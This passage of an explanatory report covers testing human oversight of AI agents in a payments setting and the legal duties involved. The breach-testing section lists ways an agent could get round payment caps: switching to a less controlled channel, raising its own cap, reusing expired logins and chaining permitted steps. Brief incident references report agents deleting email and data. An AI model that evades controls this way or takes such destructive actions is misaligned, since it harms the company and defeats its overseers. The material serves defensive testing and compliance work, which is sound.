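The measures in the last column reduce the agent's authority and don't punish the clerks. If clerks could lose their jobs for missing a forgery, they would refuse anything doubtful and warn each other about the tests.

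Experts disagree about whether to test on the live system. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode in which an AI system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. It would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control".

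Both can be right, because the two tests carry different risks. If a stop drill goes badly, some invoices go out late. In AESIA's example, if a doctor approves a deliberately wrong insulin dose, a software fault could send it to the patient. So the company can test on the live system where the worst result is a delay, and on a copy where it could be a loss.

### Attempted breaches in a safe copy

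*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reviewed the code of agent projects and found mostly conventional regression tests, which check that a software change hasn't broken something that used to work. Tests of forbidden actions, attacks hidden in untrusted text, and multi-step tool use were much less systematic. Exceptions include the Cordum project, which tests attack scenarios aimed at its own approvals and limits, and Google's Gemini CLI, which checks whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

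In a copy of the payments system, the tester can send a forbidden tool call straight to the payment service without first persuading the model to make it. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, so a hundred identical attempts prove little more than one. The tester should vary the route instead:

- Pay through another channel, such as the bank's bulk-upload page. Stephen T, in *Response to Consultation*, warns that agents and the people manipulating them will use the least controlled channel.
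- Raise the cap first, then make the payment. Stephen T wants changes to an agent's limits to be as easy to detect as breaches of them.
- Use a login that should have expired.
- Have the model itself try to reach a forbidden result through several permitted steps.

A test can also pass because it doesn't measure anything. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, guards against this with 50 tests of its own checks. Each introduces a fault and requires the check to fail. The payments company can do the same by removing the cap from the copy and running the breach tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't test the cap.

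The copy also has to resemble the live system. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so the company should run a full day's 400 invoices through its copy. It can then run one harmless test on the live system by trying to pay one cent to an account that the company owns but has left off the allowlist. If the payment goes through, the company has found a serious fault.

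### Threat images in airport luggage scans

For years, airports have tested the security officers who review X-ray scans during live work. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the officer spots it, and the officer gets feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. At many European airports, officers who miss too many images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

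The images are also meant to make officers better at finding real weapons. People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which participants detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms, looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that there was nothing to find. Projected threats make targets less rare and show officers how well they are doing, when they would otherwise go years without finding a bomb.

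Riz à Porta and colleagues sampled 600 of the images from one European airport, where officers detected 88% of projected threats, and had 51 professional screeners rate how realistic the images were. After correcting for their oversampling of missed threats, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

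Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how well officers would detect real threats. Even if the officers caught every unrealistic image, they caught at least roughly 82% of the realistic ones ((88 − 34) ÷ 66). The rate for real threats could be lower still, because a carefully hidden bomb may be harder to spot than a realistic image, and the raters may have missed flaws in some images.

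The scores are more reliable for comparing officers than for estimating how many bombs get through. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that officers who do well on projected threats also do well on certification tests. The evidence that projection improves the detection of real weapons is less direct and comes from studies of rarity and feedback, because real threats are too rare for airports to count the ones their officers miss.

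### Seeded tests at the payments company

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, placed among real requests to check whether reviewers catch it. The ICO lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as a way to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

Suppose internal audit adds three forged bank-detail changes a day to the ten real ones. The clerks know that tests happen but not which requests are tests. If a clerk approves a forgery, the enforcement point discards the change, and the screen shows what the clerk missed. As a backup, every forged request names an account that the company owns. This answers most of AESIA's objection to live errors, because if the enforcement point failed to discard a change, the payment would still go to the company.

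The auditors need to prepare for the telephone call, because a real supplier will think it is under attack if a clerk rings about a forged letter. They can ask a few suppliers to cooperate, or set up a test supplier and answer its telephone themselves. They should set up the test supplier months in advance, because a lack of past invoices would reveal the test.

Each forgery should have a genuine twin, as *SEAM*'s harmful tasks do. The two requests might come from the same kind of supplier, with the same wording and a similar new account, and differ only in what the supplier says on the telephone. This matters because a clerk who refuses both has not detected the forgery. *SEAM* also checks that the files an agent can open don't reveal which version it has. For the same reason, an employee who didn't write the forgeries should try to pick them out by appearance alone. If the employee can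 do so because the forgeries all arrive at nine o'clock or share an odd reference number, the clerks will soon learn to spot them the same way.

### How many seeded requests are enough?

Suppose a reviewer misses a share p of forgeries. The chance of catching n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer catches them all, the company can exclude a miss rate of p or more at 95% confidence when

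(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 5%, the smallest such n is 59, which takes 20 working days at three requests a day. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 requests, or 31 working days.

| Miss rate to exclude | Requests if none missed | Requests if one missed | Working days if none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 10 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 20 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 100 |

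The company has to choose between the plans before it starts the test. Suppose it plans for 59 requests, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93. That gives a reviewer who really misses 5% of requests two chances to pass, which raises the probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that anyone who checks results repeatedly needs a statistical procedure designed for repeated checks.

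Good reviewers also often fail short tests. Someone who misses only 2% of forgeries has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. A test that uses 181 forged requests and allows up to four misses rules out the same 5% miss rate and raises that reviewer's chance of passing to about 70%, but it takes 61 working days.

Even the best group in the published experiments approved 24% of harmful requests, so a 5% limit on misses may be unrealistic. The company's reviewers had to catch only half the forgeries for the review to be worthwhile. In a test with 59 requests, 22 or fewer misses would rule out a miss rate of 50% or more. A team that missed 14 would fail the strict test but would have shown that its review saves money. The company could then keep the review and look for another safeguard against the remaining forgeries.

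### Repeated decisions and rare dangers

The formula assumes independent decisions, but decisions by the same clerk have a lot in common. A clerk who doesn't know to look at the date of the last telephone change will miss every forgery that depends on it. If several clerks make m decisions each, n in total, the results are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent decisions, where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same clerk. With three clerks, 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 decisions are worth about 21. If the clerks caught everything, the company could exclude a miss rate of about 13%, not 5%. More testing soon stops helping, because three clerks with this correlation can never supply more than the equivalent of 30 independent decisions.

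That ceiling matters if the company wants to predict how next year's clerks will perform. To learn about its three current clerks, it can test each with 59 requests, which takes 59 working days. The requests must differ, because 59 copies of one forged letter amount to a single test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* similarly warns against counting tasks that share a history as independent.

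Seeding also affects the catch rate it is meant to measure. About 1% of the company's bank-detail changes are forged. With three seeded forgeries a day, that share rises to about 24% of the changes a clerk sees, so the clerk is likely to be more suspicious than usual. The measured catch rate is therefore valid only while the seeding continues. Seeding one forgery a day would reduce the share to 10%, but the test would take three times as long. Airports solve this by seeding continuously, and the company could do the same at a lower rate.

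Some dangers are too rare or too unfamiliar for any such test. A reviewer would have to catch 2,995 forgeries in a row to rule out a miss rate of 0.1%. At three forgeries per working day, that would take about four years. The auditors also can't write a forgery that nobody has thought of, and a fraudster who learns how the clerks check will try something else. Outsiders paid to invent new tricks can find weaknesses, but if they find none, the company has learned only that these people failed. The company has to rely on its caps against such dangers.

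### Unannounced stop drills

At 12:40 on a Thursday, the tester starts sending one-cent payments under the wrong supplier names to accounts that the company owns. Only the tester and the finance director know about the test. The tester times the response from the first wrong payment rather than from the alert, so that the result includes the time taken to notice the fault. The log then shows when the alert appeared, when the clerk made a decision and when the payment service began refusing requests.

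The drill continues after the clerk presses stop. The tester tries the agent's old logins and open sessions, asks a sub-agent to make a payment, and checks whether the overnight job restarts the agent. Meanwhile, the clerk has to keep the business running. Chabria wants a rehearsed plan that covers who has authority, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customers. AESIA likewise pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan. The company's clerks can't process 400 invoices a day by hand, so they need to plan which ones to process first, probably those due that day.

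Suppose that ten drills take 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 44 minutes from the first wrong payment to the stop. The median is 12.5 minutes and the average is 15.6, both within the 30-minute recall window. But in the slowest drill, 14 payments would have become final before anyone stopped the agent. A report that gives only the median would leave out this most important result, so the company should also report the worst time and its cause, such as the duty clerk being at lunch while the deputy was on holiday.

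Ten drills are also a small sample. Even if all ten had finished within 30 minutes, the company could rule out only failure rates of about 26% or more. It can learn faster by holding some drills when a failure seems most likely, such as at lunch, during a shift change or on Friday evening. It should report these separately from drills at random times, because their results are a poor guide to a typical day.

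### The proposal for tested deactivation

Financial regulators have considered making such drills a standard expectation. The FSB (2026) invited comments on its June draft until 22 July. The draft already mentioned kill switches, as Certavixx Technologies noted in its response. Stephen T, who has worked in fraud detection and financial crime compliance for two decades, asked the FSB to go further and treat deactivation as a control that firms design, measure and test. For high-risk agents, the proposal has three parts:

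1. A time limit from the decision to stop an agent to its full deactivation.
2. Withdrawal of all the agent's logins, active sessions and tool access, and of any logins it has passed to sub-agents.
3. Regular exercises like those that firms already hold for fires and computer failures.

Stephen T also asked for a published case study of a deactivation exercise, from detection to the review afterwards. That would help smaller firms, which may never have seen one.

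Stephen T cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals as evidence of need. When asked where their institution was least prepared for AI risk, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols and 37.83% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. American Banker added these together in its headline and wrote that 72% of banks "lack" the two things. That overstates the findings, because only about 79 people chose kill switches, and a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place.

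The proposal's second part is its best, because leaving a login active can undo a stop. The time limit is weaker because it starts at the decision. In the earlier example of a slow stop, the clerk acted within three minutes of reading the alert, so the company could have met a five-minute limit and still lost money. A second limit, counted from the first wrong payment, would cover the delay that caused most of the damage.

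Stephen T asks each firm to define its own time limit, so a trading firm could choose seconds and the payments company minutes. This flexibility may matter to firms that would otherwise find the proposal too prescriptive, since the FSB's practices are voluntary. The Express Tribune's report on the final guidance in October mentions approval triggers but not deactivation tests. A company can adopt the idea anyway, since a drill takes an hour or two and delays some invoices.

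### Restoring a known state

Stopping an agent can leave work unfinished. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, treats completing that work and reconciling the results as a separate task from testing whether recovery can be trusted. The payments company needs to do both.

In a copy of the system, the tester saves all the records, lets a faulty agent run for 14 minutes and stops it at an awkward moment. The worst moment may be just after the bank has accepted a payment but before the log has recorded it. If the company restores the queue from the log, the invoice will still be in it and the agent will pay it again. Another bad moment is between a change of account number and the email that confirms it.

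The accounts team then restores the records and compares them with the saved ones, the bank statement and the legitimate changes made in the meantime. It counts invoices paid twice, invoices not paid at all and supplier records with the wrong account. It also measures how long the work took and how old the newest usable backup was. PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old backup after its accident. A restoration exercise would have revealed beforehand that it had no newer usable one.

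The team should list the effects it couldn't undo, such as emails already sent, and what it did instead. A long list means more of the agent's actions need approval before they happen.

### Routine measures and how they mislead

Between tests, the company can watch figures that its software already collects.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | Almost none for months | A good agent makes few requests that deserve refusal |
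| False alarms | Clerks dismiss nearly every alert | A fall may mean that the alert has become less sensitive and misses real faults |
| Decision time | Approvals within a few seconds | Experienced clerks are fast, and a slow one may have left the screen open |
| Reasons for refusal | Blank or always the same | Clerks can pick the first item on a menu |
| Telephone checks | Approvals without a matching call | A call may go to the fraudster's number |

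Denials are especially hard to interpret. If two of a month's 210 bank-detail changes are forged, a perfect reviewer refuses two requests and a reviewer who approves everything refuses none. Nobody could distinguish these two reviewers by one month's denial rate. Auditors can distinguish them with seeded tests, because they know the right answer to each test request.

Average review times can also look acceptable when people barely check some cases. A clerk at the payments company might study every request with a red warning but approve everything else within three seconds. The company should therefore compare how clerks review requests that the software marked as low-risk with how they review the rest. The ICO found a similar problem among employers who used AI to score job applicants. The employers argued that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves, but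 the managers often seemed unlikely to look at applicants with low scores, and the employers couldn't consistently show how they had reduced this over-reliance.

Catches and false alarms have to be read together. A reviewer's decision has four possible outcomes, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains for airports, because a bag may or may not contain a threat and the officer may or may not report one. Researchers often combine the results in a measure of how well a person tells threats from harmless items:

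d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well a person can tell threats from harmless items. H is the share of threats the person catches, F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly refuses 10% of honest changes. After a few quiet months, the same clerk catches 75% and wrongly refuses 3%. In both cases d′ is about 2.56, so the clerk can still tell forgeries from honest changes as well as before but now needs more evidence to refuse a change.

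*XRIndex*, a study of X-ray screening, reports this pattern when threats become rarer. People become less willing to report a threat and faster to say there is none, while d′ stays the same. More training in recognising forgeries would therefore do little for this clerk. More frequent seeded tests might help, and so might a manager who doesn't complain about every refused supplier.

### When to test again

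A test result applies to the combination of model, software, environment and people that was tested, and may no longer apply if any of these changes. Zhu and Cai make the same point about agents' performance with the formula S = (M, H, E, U), which represents an agent as a model, its harness, its environment and whoever delegates authority to it. AESIA asks for special attention whenever a new version includes new data or a changed model. Stephen T's further reasons for attention are unusual behaviour, the passage of time and a change in the person or organisation accountable for the agent.

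| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Breach attempts, a stop drill and the restoration exercise; seeded tests if the model writes anything the reviewer sees |
| New tool | Breach attempts through that tool, restoration of whatever it can change, and seeded tests for any new kind of request |
| Wider permission | Breach attempts at the new limit and a new calculation of the largest possible loss |
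| New reviewers, a new screen or a heavier workload | Seeded tests; a stop drill if the duty clerks have changed |
| A real accident or a failed test | The failed test, after the repair, and any other test that relies on the same part |
| A year without any of these | Everything |

Full retesting can take longer than the interval between updates. If the provider releases a new model every month and the seeded test takes 20 working days, the company will barely finish one test before it needs to start the next. It can avoid much of this retesting by keeping text written by the model off the approval screen. If reviewers see only original documents and values from the payment service, a new model changes less of what they judge, although it may still make new kinds of mistakes.

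Once a new model has passed the breach attempts, the company can give it a small share of the work, which engineers call a canary. For two weeks, the model might handle 20 invoices a day, none above €400, with a clerk approving each payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends such a stage but warns against treating it as a statistical guarantee. Even if all 200 payments over the ten working days are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or six wrong payments a day once the model handles all 400 daily invoices.

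## What laws and regulators require the document to show

A company that has tested its reviewers, caps and stop button may have to show the results to a regulator. In the European Union, whether it must depends mainly on what the agent is for, because the EU AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents. The Act has no separate category for them, so an agent is high-risk on the same grounds as any other AI system.

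### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses.

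Paying company invoices is not on the list, so the payments agent is probably not high-risk. The nearest entry covers credit scoring of individuals, and it exempts fraud detection.

Suppose the same company considers a second agent, which reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails the rejections. The employment entry in Annex III covers this agent. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only put CVs into a common format. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their work history is almost certainly profiling.

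The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

Read literally, this could also make the payments company a deployer of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow, if it bought an agent that the vendor advertised for "any office task", even if the agent only paid invoices. It is unclear whether the Commission wants that result. The company can avoid the question by choosing an agent whose instructions and sales material limit it to payments.

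Under the draft, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, adding a human reviewer or splitting the work among several agents would also fail to take a system out of the high-risk class. A reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. If one agent extracted facts from CVs, a second scored them and a third sent the emails, regulators would assess all three as a single system.

### The dates, and what is still missing

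The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III uses, including the hiring agent, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement came in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. That was six days before the original deadline.

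Older systems have a grace period. The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarified the scope of this period. Relying on the grace period is risky for an agent, because providers replace agents' models and add tools every few months, and a regulator could well regard one of those updates as a significant change of design.

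The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. As of October 2026, only the standard on quality management was out. The one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development. Until it is out, providers have to work out from the Act's wording what counts as adequate oversight.

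The European Commission's guidelines on classification are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reported that the consultation would run until 23 June. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements and on how providers, deployers and others share responsibility.

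The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Commission says the developer of the underlying model has some obligations. A model's autonomy and use of tools can contribute to its designation as a model with systemic risk. If it is designated, its developer must take agentic use into account when managing those risks. The payments company has no such duty, but it can ask its provider what the developer found.

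### Article 14, one capability at a time

Article 14 deals with human oversight and begins with design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must then enable its overseers to do five things, which the Act letters from (a) to (e):

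- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter who oversees the hiring agent should know, for example, that it often misreads foreign qualifications. The recruiter should also be able to see when something changes, such as a sudden run of rejections for applicants over 50.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This applies especially to systems that recommend a decision to a person, as the hiring agent does when it ranks applicants.
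- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 72 means little to a recruiter who doesn't know what it measures or whether the gap between 72 and 69 matters.
- **(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all.** A recruiter can easily move an applicant up the ranking, but can't unsend a rejection. If the agent's emails wait for three days before they go out, the power to reverse is real.
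- **(e) Intervene or stop the system in a safe state.** For the hiring agent, the safe state might be that no emails leave and every applicant stays in the running.

The wording of (b) is weak because a provider could argue that one slide in a training course makes reviewers aware of automation bias. Yet in the experiment on manipulated agents described earlier, most people missed the attack even after a warning. The five capabilities concern what overseers are able to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and no limit on how long they may take to stop the system.

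The word "effectively" at the start of the Article supports the opposite reading. If a recruiter has every button and explanation but approves whatever the agent recommends, it is hard to argue that people can effectively oversee it. Courts will have to decide how strictly to interpret the word. Meanwhile, seeded tests and stop drills are the best evidence a company can prepare, because they show what its overseers did with the capabilities.

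Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

### The records behind the oversight

Other articles determine most of the paperwork, and they divide it between provider and deployer.

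| Subject | The provider's duty | The deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, reduce and test for them throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Monitor the system; suspend it and report if it presents a risk (Article 26) |
| Technical file | Write it before the system goes on the market and keep it current (Article 11, Annex IV) | None |
| Logs | Build a system that records events automatically (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
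| Instructions | Explain the system's limits and oversight measures (Article 13) | Follow them (Article 26) |
| Overseers | Supply the interface and controls they need (Article 14) | Appoint competent, trained people and give them authority and support (Article 26) |

Under Article 9, the provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, then control what remains, and also give deployers the information and training they need. The provider of the hiring agent should therefore fix a known bias in its rankings if it can, rather than leave recruiters to correct it. This partly answers Green's complaint that oversight rules excuse flawed algorithms. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, so they cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

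Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the system's design, known limitations, risk-management system, and changes over its lifetime, and to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also assess which oversight measures the system needs. But Annex IV doesn't require anyone to measure how well reviewers perform, so a provider could describe an approval screen in detail without testing it on a person.

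For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance. No outside body inspects the file before the system goes on sale, but authorities can demand it later. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but only the logs of remote biometric identification systems must name the people who verified the results. A hiring agent's log could therefore meet the requirements without showing which recruiter approved a rejection. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, since a rejected applicant might bring a discrimination claim later.

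Deployers also have duties to the people affected. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and must tell applicants if it uses one to make or help make decisions about them. An applicant significantly affected by such a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it.

Both columns of the table will apply to many companies. If the payments company built the hiring agent itself on a rented model and put it into use under its own name, it would be both the provider and the deployer. It would then have to write the technical file and the instructions, including the parts that depend on what the model's developer is willing to disclose.

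### Spain's more concrete advice

AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, has published a non-binding guide that turns Article 14 into practical measures. The agency revised the guide in December 2025 and plans to update it for the Omnibus. The guide uses two hypothetical systems as examples, an insulin pump and a program that proposes how much aid poor families should get.

Its most useful measure fills the gap in the logging rules. For each case, a system should record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. An auditor could use this record to find every case in which a recruiter changed the hiring agent's ranking and every week in which recruiters made no changes.

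In its advice on interpretation, AESIA also says that the officials who grant aid should be able to see more than a score and an explanation. They should see how accurate the system's past predictions were and whether similar families got similar results. The system should be able to give a rejected family a plain-language explanation of what would have to be different for them to qualify. For the hiring agent, the equivalent might be "Two more years of bookkeeping experience would have put this application on the shortlist." A recruiter who knows the job needs no bookkeeping would see the mistake at once.

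The guide is stricter than the Act about approval. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It doesn't particularly recommend letting the system act and correcting it afterwards, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. Article 14 contains no such general rule. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which could also mean approving some decisions and supervising the rest.

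If 200 people apply for a job and the agent shortlists 15, a recruiter who spends three minutes on each of the 185 rejections will need more than nine hours. An employer that hires often might conclude that the agent saves it nothing. It could instead have the agent rank applicants without rejecting any, so that a recruiter reads down the list until there are enough good candidates. The applicants at the bottom would still depend on the agent's judgement, so the recruiter should also read a random sample of them.

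AESIA's guide ends with a list of 32 documents. According to the list's labels, the provider writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and both contribute to one on biometric identification. The deployer's documents include its requirements for the system, its governance model, and an explanation of whether people approve actions in advance or supervise them afterwards. The list also shows how a company could comply through paperwork alone. Twenty-four of the 32 are requirements or manuals for six other articles of the Act, with a separate set for each. None is a report of how reviewers performed in a test, even though the guide recommends testing them with deliberate errors.

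### Data protection turns on the reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to companies that use agents, regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

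Involving a recruiter doesn't stop the hiring agent from being high-risk under the AI Act, but meaningful involvement can take the agent's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK has written this test into its own law, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it.

European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a token review is not enough. The hiring managers in the ICO's findings seemed to skip applicants with low scores. They may have made real decisions about the applicants they read about, while the software alone decided about the others. An employer therefore has to show meaningful review for both groups.

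The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, the hiring agent's ranking could itself be an automated decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. An employer that wants to argue otherwise needs records of cases in which recruiters did not follow the ranking.

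### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write separate rules for AI. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Mills Review, which examined AI in financial services for the FCA, found the existing principles broadly adequate. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, explains how those principles apply to agents.

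A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company supplied the agent. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks these create, and which controls would manage the risks in real time and under stress. An oversight document with action limits, approval rules and stop drills would show most of this. The phrase "under stress" suggests that some drills should take place when a lot has gone wrong at once, for instance when a bank's website is down and half the team is ill.

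The FCA's expectations rest on existing rules, some of them strict. Its Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. After a year of publicly reported accidents, a bank would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent deleting data or paying the wrong account.

The FCA doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its separate guidance for consumers describes both approving individual transactions and letting an agent operate within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA has also begun to publish examples from its supervision and testing work in *AI in financial services* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the examples of good and poor practice include the point that agents need clear limits to protect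 consumers.

Suppliers of agents may need FCA authorisation to operate. Albu notes that a business can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, and that an agent may come under the rules later as it gains functions. The supplier of an agent that only shows a customer's bills might not need authorisation until an update lets the agent pay them.

The payments company buys steel and doesn't make loans or investments, so these expectations don't apply to it directly. They could still affect it through a British bank. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and how they would establish that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and who consented. A bank might well ask the company about these points before giving its agent a login.

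### The FSB's advice on responsibility

The FSB's June draft also addresses financial firms, but its practices are voluntary. The FSB describes them as a menu, not an international standard, and says that firms that follow them must still comply with local law.

Two of the practices concern records as well as oversight. One is to define responsibilities and accountability throughout the organisation. The other is to assess how important and risky each use of AI is, both at the start and afterwards. In practice, a firm needs an inventory of its agents so that it can keep reassessing all of them.

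A useful inventory entry for the payments agent would list its individual identifier, its purpose, the systems it can access, the date of its last assessment, the person accountable for it and who is responsible at each stage. The company would keep old versions of the entry, because the person who chose the agent may have left by the time a forged payment goes through.

Inspectors can also start by comparing the inventory with the list of active logins. Any login that doesn't belong to a listed agent indicates either an error in the records or an agent that nobody oversees.

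### What applies to the payments company

The following table shows which texts bind the company if it operates in the EU, and how they apply to the two agents.

| Text | Status | Payments agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Probably exempt | Covered |
| AI Act: transparency rules | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Covered if it writes to people | Covered if it writes to people |
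| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Seldom relevant | Relevant to every rejection |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Advice | Help to justify the classification | Help to justify the classification |
| European standard on oversight | Voluntary and unfinished | Optional | Would make compliance easier to show |
| AESIA's guide | Advice | A source of ideas for tests | A checklist for Article 14 |
| FCA's expectations | Explain rules that bind financial firms | Indirect, through a British bank | Not relevant |
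| FSB's practices | Advice to financial firms | Optional | Optional |

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act require an AI system that interacts directly with people to make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The payments agent emails suppliers, so its messages should say that an AI agent sent them. This also helps the company, because a supplier who knows an AI is writing may be quicker to phone a person when an email looks wrong.

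Article 22 could occasionally matter for payments too. Most suppliers are companies, which have no rights under the GDPR, but some are self-employed people. If the agent froze all payments to a freelance translator over suspected fraud, she might be unable to pay her rent. A clerk should therefore review any freeze that lasts more than a day or two.

The Act's high-risk rules don't require the company to hold a stop drill or seed false requests for an agent that only pays invoices. The legal minimum is a poor guide to how much oversight such an agent needs, because the Act ranks systems by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that sends €594,000 to a fraudster in an hour could bankrupt the company without endangering any of these.

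The company should still record why it considers the agent exempt. The entry might read:

> This agent pays invoices from existing suppliers. It does not rank, select or evaluate people, and nobody may use it to do so. The head of accounts payable reviews this entry before the agent gets a new task or tool.

The review matters because a company can change an agent's legal status by giving it a new task. Suppose a manager asks the payments agent to sort job applications. Under the European Commission's draft, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the provider's duties. Regulators would then require the company to have a risk-management system and a technical file for software that somebody else wrote.

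Less obviously, the company could also end up using a high-risk system when it supervises its own reviewers, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Ordinary software that counts how many seeded forgeries each clerk caught is not an AI system. But if the company used an agent to read the approval logs and judge which clerks were careless, that agent would probably be high-risk, even though the system the clerks oversee is not.

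## Can one document serve both reliability and compliance?

A clerk who has just seen three mismatched supplier names needs to know how to stop the payments agent, while an inspector wants to know why the agent falls outside Annex III of the EU AI Act. Neither needs the other's information. The company could write a manual for the accounts team and a separate file for regulators, or it could try to satisfy both with one oversight document.

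### What operators and inspectors both need

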